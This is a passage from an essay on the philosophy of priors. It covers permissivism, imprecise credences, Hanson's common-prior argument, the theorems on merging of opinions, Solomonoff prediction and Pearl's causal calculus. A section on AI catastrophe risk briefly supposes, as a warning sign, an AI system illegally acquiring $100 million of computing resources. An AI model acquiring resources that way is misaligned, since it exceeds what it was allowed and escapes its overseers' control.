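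Another argument for uniqueness concerns what we use the word "rational" for. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, argue that calling people rational helps us decide whose opinions to defer to, and that permissivism clashes with this practice. Suppose you learn that a rational stranger has studied all your evidence and has a credence of 90% in some claim. You can adopt 90% if uniqueness is true, but if permissivism is true, you first need to know whether the stranger's prior resembles yours. Meacham, in *Deference and Uniqueness*, replies that such arguments require a particular kind of deference principle, which he thinks we have reasons to reject. His view fits ordinary practice fairly well, since people often ask about an expert's general outlook before adopting the expert's opinion.

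In the abstract of a talk called *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield later suggested that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. That seems plausible for Bayesians. Both sides agree that the evidence and the prior together determine what to believe. If nobody can show that a person's prior is mistaken, it may not matter much whether we also call it irrational.

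### Sets of priors

A permissivist may let one person have a credence of 10% and another 80%. On the *imprecise* view, a person with poor evidence shouldn't have either number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example of such evidence before arguing against the view. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetries for judging how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and it seems equally silly to answer 54%, 18% or 91%.

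The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley held that, in cases like this, a precise credence is more definite than the evidence warrants. They proposed representing a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. The person conditionalizes each function on new evidence, and their credence in a claim is the range of probabilities the functions assign to it.

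Suppose, for example, that someone's set contains every prior in the family (k + a)/(n + 2a) with a between 1/2 and 100. After nine white balls, her credence that the tenth is white ranges from 52% to 95%. She is offered a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the tenth ball is white. Buying it gains 25 cents on average under the prior with a = 1/2 and loses about 18 cents under the prior with a = 100. The expected gain is positive when a is below 6.75 and negative when a is above 6.75, so the set doesn't determine whether she should buy. At 40 cents, buying has an expected gain under every prior in the set, and at 97 cents it has an expected loss under every one.

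A set can also represent how much evidence someone has. After 900 white balls in a row, the range narrows to between 91% and 99.9%. But it narrows this much only because a is limited to 100. If the set contained every prior with a above 1/2, its lower end would stay at 50% however many white balls she saw, because a large enough value of a can outweigh any amount of evidence. A person with an imprecise credence therefore still has to choose which priors to include, and the evidence doesn't determine that choice either.

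In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Anthony DiGiovanni defended imprecise credences to a critic who thought they complicated Bayesian reasoning for no compelling reason. DiGiovanni asked what the critic's prior was that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence originating on Earth would have values close to those of people alive today, and why that prior was the only accurate representation of what the critic knew. The critic didn't name one, and thought the two of them disagreed about who had the burden of proof. DiGiovanni considered it a strong claim that a single prior represents anybody's knowledge of such a question.

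Another participant distinguished three reasons why people might fail to report a single prior. There may be no prior that uniquely represents their knowledge, there may be one that they don't use, or they may use it but be able to report it only approximately. This participant would treat all three cases as imprecise in practice, but only in the first is there no correct prior. Levi, Joyce and Walley had that case in mind, and Elga stresses that, on their view, better computers wouldn't help. The difficulty of naming a number is only weak evidence for the first case over the others, because a question can have a correct answer that most people can't give, such as the trillionth digit of pi.

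Elga objects that nobody can explain how people with imprecise credences should act. Suppose your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession. You know in advance that both are coming and that your opinion of H won't change in between. On Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. If you accept both, you gain $5 whether or not H is true.

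| Credence in H | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 50% | +$2.50 | +$2.50 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | +$10.00 | +$5 |

Bet A is favourable to anyone whose credence is below 60%, and Bet B to anyone whose credence is above 40%. A person with a precise credence therefore always wants at least one of them. But each bet is favourable on some credences in your set and unfavourable on others, so it seems you may refuse A and then refuse B. You would then get nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who cared only about money would do this.

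Levi accepted that it could be rational to refuse both bets. Elga has no further argument against someone who accepts this, and simply invites readers to imagine the case vividly and agree with him. He does have arguments against several other ways out:

- **Use the midpoint.** You could bet as if your credence were 45%, the middle of the range. But you would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and this is as odd as having a credence of exactly 45%.
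- **Let each choice narrow the range.** If you refuse A, you could drop the priors that favoured it, and the remaining ones would favour B. But a person who is unsure about rain and puts on a poncho would then have to become confident of rain, without any new evidence about the weather.
- **Assess whole plans or sequences.** You could count refusing both as irrational even though each refusal is permissible by itself. Elga replies by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she has just refused A or never received that offer, her choice about B has the same consequences, so he thinks it must be subject to the same rational requirements.

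Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga's treatment of Sally is open to challenge. By the time she considers B, she can no longer get the certain $5, so she can't lose it by refusing B. If she made a mistake, it was refusing A when she could foresee that she would also refuse B.

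One decision rule does take foresight into account. It evaluates each option by its average gain under the least favourable prior in the set, and chooses the option with the highest result. Someone who follows this rule can predict that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, since together they guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone has a worst average of −$7.50. She therefore accepts A and then B. Elga originally claimed that rules of this kind permit refusing both bets, but in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) he conceded that his criticisms do not apply to this one.

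He added that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose H is the claim about toothpaste, and someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The average gain is $1, so you want the bet. Somebody who has seen both the coin and the next object then offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with toothpaste or tails without. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the object is toothpaste, so your credence in heads widens from 50% to a range of 10% to 80%. If they don't match, it widens to a range of 20% to 90%. Either way, you would expect a loss under the least favourable prior, so you would turn the bet down. Since you can foresee this, you would pay up to a dollar not to be told.

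This is a strange way for a rational person to behave, but having an exact credence about the stranger's bag may be at least as strange. Even if Elga is right, he has not refuted permissivism, because, as he notes, people could be required to have precise credences while being free to have different ones. The dispute also matters outside philosophy. One argument relies on imprecise credences to conclude that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any action to another. Grilo (2026) endorsed Elga's paper in a forum post and used it to dismiss this argument.

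### The prior as a measure of concern

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) starts from the idea that a prior assigns weights to possible worlds, each with its complete history. He asks what these weights mean and considers four answers, which differ in what would make a prior correct.

| What the weights mean | What would make a prior correct | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about which one world is real | Fitting how the real world was selected | We know nothing about the selection |
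| Beliefs about which world I am in, if all are real | Fitting my chance of being in each | There is no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| How real each world is | Matching the degrees of reality | We can't find out the degrees before observing anything |
| How much I care about each world, if all are real | Matching my own values | The weights are arbitrary |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many possible worlds. Equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero otherwise.

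Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four answers. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspects it can get some information from it. With the universal prior, for example, they can tell which machine somebody used. One might answer that evolution gave us useful information before we were born. Dai replies that if we can trust that information, it is because evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which raises the question of what prior evolution started from. He leans towards the fourth answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

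The mathematics of decisions lets us treat probability as a kind of concern. To evaluate an action, decision theorists multiply the probability of each world by the value of the action's outcome there, and add up the results. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 80% and cares equally about what happens in rainy and dry worlds. Another gives it 50%, but cares four times as much about what happens in rainy worlds. Both give outcomes in rainy worlds four times the weight of outcomes in dry ones, so they will always make the same choices. Savage could recover a unique probability function from a person's preferences only because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every world.

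A commenter objected that if there is no fact about which worlds matter, people might as well choose a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything goes well for them. Dai answered that people don't choose their priors at will, any more than they choose to value everything infinitely. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds.

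The commenter then pointed out that wishing had always failed in the past. But, as with "blite", a wishful prior can fit everything that has happened so far and still predict that wishes will start working tomorrow.

Dai's answer explains why people don't change their priors to suit themselves, but it accounts less convincingly for disagreement. Suppose the two doctors give a patient different chances of having a tumour because they have different priors. Dai's fourth interpretation implies that they differ only in how much they care about worlds in which such patients have tumours, and that they don't disagree about any fact that could settle which prior is right. Most people would say that at least one doctor has misjudged how likely the tumour is. The view also requires all possible worlds to be real, which is a lot to accept to solve the problem of the priors.

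### Hanson's argument for common priors

The strongest argument that people can't simply agree to have different priors comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that experimenters had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, you would presumably give up the conviction. Hanson argues that ordinary differences between priors have causes that are similarly irrelevant to the truth.

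In the usual mathematical models, everyone knows everyone's prior, so nobody can be uncertain about how the priors arose. Hanson adds a *pre-prior*, q, for each person. It represents what that person would believe before finding out which priors nature had given to them and to everyone else. Pre-priors may differ from person to person. He then imposes a condition that he calls *pre-rationality*:

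qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here pᵢ is the prior of person i, and E is any event. The condition means that your prior should equal your pre-prior updated on the fact that nature assigned these particular priors to these people. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* puts it, agents should treat the details of their own creation "like an update".

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose her prior gives "finite" 70% and his gives it 30%. The condition then requires her pre-prior to give "finite" 70% if the priors were assigned this way, and 30% if they were swapped. Now suppose she thinks a swap was just as likely in a finite universe as in an infinite one. Then learning who got which prior tells her nothing about whether the universe is finite, so her pre-prior must give "finite" the same probability in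 both cases. She can't hold this belief and satisfy the condition, which requires different probabilities in the two cases.

If she keeps her prior, she has to believe that it would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely. The condition also implies that, given her prior, his provides no further information about the universe. He has to believe the same with the roles reversed. Genetics supports neither belief. If optimism is partly genetic, a child inherits it by chance, not because optimism is more appropriate in the world the child is born into. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

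The derivation is short and hard to fault, so a permissivist has to reject the pre-rationality condition or limit what follows from it. Hanson describes pre-priors as counterfactual. Nobody has one, because nobody has opinions before having a prior. The astronomer's prior and pre-prior can each be coherent and still together violate the condition, so the Dutch book and accuracy arguments for coherent credences don't establish it. She could ask why a pre-prior she never had should constrain her actual beliefs.

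That would be too hasty, because it would also excuse someone who went on believing in singing fleas. Schoenfield offers a way to distinguish the two cases. She considers a religious believer who learns that he would have been an atheist, on the same evidence, if he had grown up elsewhere. He might lower his confidence because his upbringing could easily have given him an *irrational* belief, or because it could easily have given him a *false* one. Schoenfield accepts only the first reason. She argues that a permissivist can't accept the second, because it would require people to give up their belief whenever the evidence permits two opposing views, even if nothing unusual had caused the belief.

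By her test, the person with the altered brain should worry, since the experimenters were trying to produce an odd belief. The astronomers needn't worry if both priors are rational, because each would have had a rational prior whichever of the two they got. But this reassurance works only if there is a principled boundary around the rational priors, which moderate permissivists have yet to provide.

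Dai's fourth interpretation provides another way to defend the astronomers' priors. If they measure how much the astronomers care about different worlds, their accidental origin is no reason to change them. Upbringing also affects whom people love, and learning this rarely makes them love anyone less.

Someone can accept pre-rationality without accepting that there is one correct prior. The astronomers could satisfy the condition by both moving to 50%, 70% or 30%, and Hanson's theorems give no reason to prefer any of these. Their pre-priors also had causes, and if those included their genes, the same reasoning would require a further prior to judge the pre-priors by.

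## Does evidence make the choice of prior harmless?

Many Bayesians would tell Hanson's two astronomers to stop arguing about their priors and collect more data. Savage and two colleagues wrote in 1963 that opinions that differ at first tend to merge as evidence comes in, and that this is one reason people call empirical research objective. If opinions always merged, it would hardly matter whether any one prior was correct.

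Suppose two people watch balls being drawn from an urn that never runs empty. Either every ball is white, or a fair coin toss decides each ball's colour. A white ball is certain on the first hypothesis and has a 50% chance on the second, so each white ball doubles the odds on "all white". Evidence that doubles the odds provides one *bit*. One person is neutral and starts at odds of 1:1, while the other doubts that all the balls are white and starts at 1:2^20, or about one in a million.

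| White balls seen | Neutral observer's odds | Credence | Doubter's odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0.5 | 1:2^20 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 2^10:1 | 0.999 | 1:2^10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 2^20:1 | 0.999999 | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2^30:1 | 0.999999999 | 2^10:1 | 0.999 |

The neutral observer's odds are always 2^20 times the doubter's, because each ball multiplies both by the same number. Their credences converge only because neither can go above 1. The first ten balls move their credences further apart, and if the draws had stopped there, the neutral observer would have been almost certain that the hypothesis was true and the doubter almost certain that it was false. Even after thirty balls, they would disagree about unlikely events. A ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black is worth about $490 to the doubter and a twentieth of a cent to the neutral observer.

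These two people at least agree about what each ball shows. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts who don't. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to another. The experts give them these chances of winning the general election:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
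| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives the first party a 42% chance, and the second gives it 58%. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 33%. The second thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race and raises its chance to 67%. Both have updated correctly on the same news. Opinions move apart like this when the evidence supports a claim under the prior of the person who already thought it more likely, and counts against it under the other person's prior.

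### The merging theorem

Perhaps such disagreements are temporary. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, they are. Let P and Q be two people's priors over endless sequences of observations, and let E_n be the first n observations, which both people see. The theorem measures their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event A, including events that depend on the whole infinite future:

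d_n = sup |P(A|E_n) − Q(A|E_n)|

("Sup" is the supremum, which is the maximum if there is one.) The condition is that each prior gives positive probability to whatever the other does:

P(A) > 0 if and only if Q(A) > 0, for every event A

If the condition holds, d_n approaches zero with probability 1 according to both P and Q. If we know only that Q gives positive probability to everything that P does, P's owner can still be certain that their opinions will merge, but Q's owner may not be.

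QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of Q's probability for the data so far to P's. Calculated with P's probabilities, the ratio's average value after the next observation equals its current value. A positive quantity with this property must eventually settle down, and the condition ensures that it doesn't settle at zero. If the two people kept making different forecasts, new observations would keep moving the ratio, so their forecasts must nearly agree by the time it has settled.

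Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended the result in 1982 to hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic. If two people give probability zero to the same sentences, their probabilities will almost surely merge, provided that the observations would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially gave heads an 11% chance and an optimist who gave it 89%, watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were only about one percentage point apart, but they still differed by 23 points on at least one claim about the long run. In 80 further simulations, with coins drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, this larger gap averaged 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 points after 2,000. It closed most slowly for coins that hardly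 ever landed heads, because the optimist's prior gave such coins almost no probability.

The theorem's guarantee is also limited because "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own probability. Both of QuantEcon's agents assigned probability zero to every exact long-run frequency, including the coin's 65%, so the theorem did not cover the coin they were watching. They converge on the right frequency anyway, for reasons specific to coin-tossing. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that a related theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

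The condition itself is the greatest difficulty. It fails for the inductive and coin-flip reasoners if their urn never runs empty. The coin-flip reasoner is certain that half the balls will be white in the long run. The inductive reasoner spreads her credence evenly over all proportions, so she assigns probability 0 to a proportion of exactly one half. Conditionalization can't change a credence of 0 or 1, so d_n stays at 1 forever. If 90% of the balls are white, her forecasts will approach 90% while his remain at 50%. Yet both reasoners give every finite run of colours a positive probability, so they could never observe anything that either considers impossible.

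Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when the condition fails but both people still consider each finite piece of evidence possible. Any prior P can be split into a part that meets the condition relative to Q, with weight δ, and a part that conflicts with Q completely. They proved that someone with prior P must give probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to *polarizing*, which means that d_n approaches 1. For instance, someone who gives equal credence to the inductive and coin-flip priors should give probability 1/2 to merging with the inductive reasoner, 1/2 to polarizing, and 0 to anything in between.

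One could try to make the condition a requirement of rationality. Nielsen and Stewart ask whose prior everyone else's would then have to match. No prior gives positive probability to every infinite sequence, because there are too many of them, so everybody's prior has blind spots and people can expect to merge only if their blind spots agree. The philosopher John Earman suggested that a shared set of zero probabilities may be part of what makes a group of people a scientific community. That may be true, but then the theorem explains how a group that already agrees about what is possible comes to agree about what is probable. (The group must also see the same evidence, which it may not if some members' priors discourage them from exploring.)

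Subjective Bayesians can easily accept all this. Savage wrote that his theory didn't guarantee agreement among all honest people. Accepting this is harder for someone who claims to have found a universal prior and relies on merging to defend it.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics call the universal prior subjective because it depends on the choice of machine, and useless because it can't be computed. Its defenders reply that the priors of different machines converge, and that computers can approximate the prior. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these two replies undermine each other.

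The first answer is correct for the universal priors themselves. Each dominates all the others, so after rescaling into proper probability functions, any two satisfy the Blackwell-Dubins condition. If one machine needs a 20-bit program to imitate another, the two machines' priors may start as far apart as those of the neutral observer and the doubter, and thirty bits of evidence would bring them into close agreement.

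Someone might use an approximation instead. It has to be computable, or it would be no easier to use than the original, and Neth assumes that it must obey the probability axioms, for the usual reasons about sure losses and accuracy. Putnam's argument therefore applies, and some computable sequence defeats the approximation. The approximation gives the first n colours of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. A second approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then don't satisfy the Blackwell-Dubins condition, and anyone who uses the second must give some probability to the two users polarizing.

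The coin-flip prior, which is computable, shows how this can happen. A man who holds it can never learn the sequence "white forever". A woman gives that sequence a probability of 1% and otherwise agrees with him. After twenty white balls, she is 99.99% sure that all the rest will be white. He still gives this a probability of zero, and will do so however many white balls they see.

Neth shows that approximations to the universal prior aren't guaranteed to converge, not that any two approximations people would actually use will diverge. A defender could therefore argue that the coin-flip prior is a hopeless approximation, and that two good ones might agree much better. But every computable prior has blind spots of this kind, including the good ones. Requiring all approximations to share the same blind spots would restore convergence, but it would also rule out some computable patterns before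 seeing any data, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Averaging two approximations gives a computable prior that covers everything either of them covers, but the average also has a blind spot.

So the defender has to give up one of the two answers. Anyone who wants to build a predictor will keep the approximation and give up guaranteed convergence. They must then defend their choice of machine and approximation method as an assumption about the data that more evidence may never correct. This position is reasonable, but subjective Bayesians already hold it about priors in general.

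The alternative is to keep convergence and accept that the prior is uncomputable. To make this easier to accept, a referee suggested that a person could adopt the universal prior as her real credences and use the approximation only to report them, as someone might use 3.14 in a calculation without believing that pi is 3.14. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if it were possible. He doubts that it is, because it seems that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

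This second option fits Solomonoff's description of his prior as a gold standard. But convergence leaves the defender with infinitely many priors rather than a unique standard. Although these priors almost surely agree in the end, at any given time some of them predict that the next ball will be black. Neth also notes that on some exceptional sequences, two universal priors never come to agree.

### When evidence is thin

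The doubter changed their mind after thirty bits of evidence because each ball bore directly on the hypothesis. Some important questions may have hardly any such evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one such question. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and astronomers keep collecting relevant data.

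The essay contrasts this with two ways of thinking about AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid and a cult reasons as Bostrom does. The essay treats the two outlooks like programming languages. Catastrophe is simple to describe in one and complicated in the other, so they give it very different prior probabilities.

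A year without a catastrophe does little to decide between two hypotheses if both predicted a quiet year. Suppose one hypothesis gives disaster a 1% chance each year and the other gives it none. Each quiet year then provides about 0.0145 bits of evidence for the second, so offsetting a prior that favors the first by 20 bits would take almost 1,400 years. If the first hypothesis instead puts all the danger after some future threshold, quiet years before the threshold provide no evidence either way.

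According to the essay, averaging over many models may not moderate the result, because a change of framework can shift the odds on a whole family of models at once. Suppose the high-risk models put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the low-risk ones put it at 5%. Someone with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the high-risk family gets an overall figure of about 90%, and someone with the opposite odds gets about 5%. The gap is limited by how hard it is to translate one framework into the other, but that limit may be too high to help.

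New evidence can also push the two sides in opposite directions, as it did with the polling experts. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, one side may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while the other may expect the scare to bring regulation in time.

A critic in the comments thought this far too pessimistic. Intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor, the critic argued, could still use physics and geology to work out what would happen if they saw one the size of a moon heading towards them. Similarly, people who disagree about AI catastrophe rely on models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and everyday facts are evidence about all of these. In the critic's view, an ideal reasoner already has more than enough evidence to overwhelm any prior on the question, and could even simulate,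 atom by atom, a million civilizations building superintelligence.

The essay's author agreed about the aliens, because the aliens already understand how meteors behave, but said that for AI the mechanisms are in dispute. Two theories can account equally well for everything seen so far and still make different predictions about catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, however much data there is. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because an ideal reasoner has to consider every possible set of laws that fits the data and can't simply simulate the true ones.

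The author is right that if the evidence doesn't favour either of two theories, the prior decides between them. But this holds for any subject, and the essay assumes, without showing, that the evidence about AI is like this. Neither Bostrom's outlook nor Yudkowsky's is precise enough for anyone to calculate how well it predicted the past decade. The critic's simulation would also need only the laws of physics for ordinary matter, which both sides accept. Someone whose prior favours "blite" could reject those laws, but neither side does. The critic therefore seems to have the better case about an ideal reasoner who shares our ordinary scientific assumptions. Real people can't run the simulation, and much of their disagreement may be about what follows from facts they already accept.

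The essay also argues that, even with the simulation, somebody must decide which simulated futures count as catastrophes. If a catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no program can always give the right verdict after a finite time, since recovery might come later. This is a good reason to avoid that definition when estimating probabilities, but it doesn't affect questions such as whether everyone will be dead by 2100.

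The essay's proposal for people who can't wait for an ideal reasoner is to agree on warning signs beforehand. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. The two sides would have to agree that this would come before a catastrophe, and also agree which way it should move their estimates. If both agreed that the event was eight times as likely on the high-risk view, seeing it would give each of them three bits of evidence for that view. They would need about seven independent signs of that strength to make up for a difference of 20 bits.

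## Do causal models supply their own content?

The sceptic of 2014 did not expect AGI to come from the theory of causal models. That theory is a good test of the comparison with the One True Prior, because its rules are exact and people have proved a lot about what they can and can't do.

### Three explanations of one correlation

Suppose X records whether a person exercised on a given day and Y records whether they felt well, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each is 1 on half of all days, and the two agree on 90% of days. Exercise might make the person feel well, feeling well might lead them to exercise, or free time might lead to both.

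A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Structural equations* add a rule for how each variable gets its value from its direct causes and from chance. All three explanations fit the numbers:

- **X causes Y:** a fair coin determines X, and Y copies X with a 10% chance of error.
- **Y causes X:** a fair coin determines Y, and X copies Y with a 10% chance of error.
- **Common cause:** a fair coin determines free time, X copies it exactly, and Y copies it with a 10% chance of error.

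The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = 1) for an *intervention*, which sets X to 1 from outside. To calculate its result, one replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into X.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, after seeing X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
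| Y = 1, after setting X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X = 1, after setting Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants to know whether to take up exercise needs the second row. A million more days of records wouldn't help them find it, because the three models agree on the probability of every possible set of records.

### What the do-calculus can do

Researchers often can't intervene, so they try to calculate the effects of interventions from observations. In 1995 Pearl published three rules for doing this, the *do-calculus*. The rules depend on whether two sets of variables are *separated* in the graph, meaning that every path between them is blocked. Observing B blocks a path through B if B is a link in a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C). If B is a common effect (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless someone observes B or something B causes.

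1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X.
2. **Treating an action as an observation.** P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. **Dropping an action.** P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w) if X and W separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X, and then those into every member of Z that isn't a direct or indirect cause of anything in W.

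Suppose a hospital has these records for a drug:

| | Share of patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, drug | 40% | 50% |
| High blood pressure, no drug | 10% | 30% |
| Normal blood pressure, drug | 10% | 90% |
| Normal blood pressure, no drug | 40% | 80% |

Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recovered, against 70% of those who didn't. But suppose nurses measured blood pressure first, and doctors then gave the drug mainly to patients with high pressure. The graph has arrows from blood pressure (Z) to the drug (X) and to recovery (Y), and another from the drug to recovery. Ordinary probability gives

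P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x))

where the sum is over both levels of blood pressure. Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y|x, z), and rule 3 turns the second into P(z). Both can be read off the records. The chance of recovery comes to 70% if everyone takes the drug and 55% if nobody does, so the drug helps.

Now suppose that doctors handed out the drug at random, that nurses measured blood pressure afterwards, and that the drug raises it. The arrow now points from the drug to blood pressure. Rule 2 then gives P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x), so the chance of recovery is 58% with the drug and 70% without it, and the drug does harm. The records are the same and the rules are correct in both cases, so the doctors have to know which graph describes their hospital.

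Pearl conjectured that whenever the graph and the observed probabilities determine an effect, his three rules and ordinary probability are sufficient to derive a formula for it. Huang and Valtorta (2012) proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, first published in 2006, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently in 2006. Huang and Valtorta also showed that rule 1 is redundant, since applying rule 2 and then rule 3 has the same result. Some effects have no such formula. For example, if exercise and feeling well share a hidden cause and exercise also affects how people feel, the observed probabilities don't determine the size of its effect.

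The calculus is not complete for every kind of data. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirmed the classical results but found a counterexample with four observed variables. In it, X and Z have a hidden common cause, X causes W, and Z causes T. Researchers have data on the pairs (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W), and want the joint probabilities of W and T, which nobody has measured together. The available data determine the answer, but no sequence of the calculus's rules can derive it.

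In their two-valued example, the correlation between W and T equals the correlation of X with T, times that of Z with W, divided by that of X with Z. If X and Z are uncorrelated, all three are zero and the formula becomes 0/0, although the right answer is zero. Every derivation in the calculus yields a single formula made by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and Kivva and colleagues proved that no such formula covers every case. The gap is fairly harmless here, because anyone can treat the zero case separately. It doesn't come from a missing graph, since the researchers already have the graph.

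### What has to come from outside

Pearl sorts questions into three layers. The first is about what we would see, the second about what would happen if we did something, and the third about what would have happened if we had done something else. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer don't determine all the answers at the next (the *causal hierarchy theorem*). "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

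The probabilities of observations (the first layer) never determine the effects of interventions (the second). If the variables in a model depend on each other, one can build another model in which a single hidden variable determines all of them and none affects any other. Both models give the same probabilities for everything anyone might observe, but in the new one, intervening on one variable never changes another. Someone who denies that anything they have measured causes anything else they have measured can therefore fit any observational data perfectly. Like the gambler whose coherent prior fits every past draw from the urn, they can't be refuted with larger samples or faster computers.

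Experiments don't answer every question at the third layer. Suppose a randomized trial has confirmed that half of all patients survive, with or without a treatment. One patient took the treatment and died. Would he have survived without it? Two of Bareinboim and colleagues' models predict the same results for every trial but imply different answers to this question. In one, the treatment does nothing, so he would have died anyway. In the other, the treatment saves half of all patients and kills the other half, so he would certainly have lived.

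Bareinboim and colleagues trace the slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out" to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*. Cartwright started from the natural proposal that C causes E if C makes E more likely among people who are alike in all the other causes of E. To use this test, a researcher must already know the other causes. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, a set of course notes, describes her example of contraceptive pills. The pills can produce a chemical that causes thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Depending on the size of each effect, women on the pill may get thrombosis more often than other women, less often, or exactly as often. Comparing only women who aren't pregnant would hide the benefit, so a researcher has to know how the pill works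 to choose the right comparison.

People can sometimes work out part of a graph from observations by assuming that such effects never cancel exactly. Suppose rain and a neighbour's sprinkler are independent of each other, but both are correlated with wet grass. Under this assumption, wet grass causes neither of them, because if it did, rain and the sprinkler would be correlated too. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that researchers can often discover fragments of a graph this way. The assumption doesn't help with exercise and feeling well, since all three explanations satisfy it.

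The assumption also needs a defence. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), researchers sometimes justify causal assumptions by background knowledge, and sometimes by showing that they exclude only a negligible ("measure zero") set of the possible models. Models with exact cancellation form such a set, but treating them as improbable amounts to adopting a smooth prior over models. Someone who knows that a room has a thermostat shouldn't use that prior, because a thermostat is designed to keep the temperature the same however cold it gets outside, which makes exact or nearly exact cancellation quite likely.

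### How far the graph resembles the prior

The graph and the prior therefore play similar roles in their theories. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a question, some data and a model encoding the user's assumptions about causes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise start from the need for assumptions beyond those of an analysis of associations. *Causality* (2018) gives a causal counterpart to Savage's theorem, deriving a causal graph and beliefs about interventions from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Like Savage's prior, this graph represents the views of the person who has the preferences, and those views may be mistaken.

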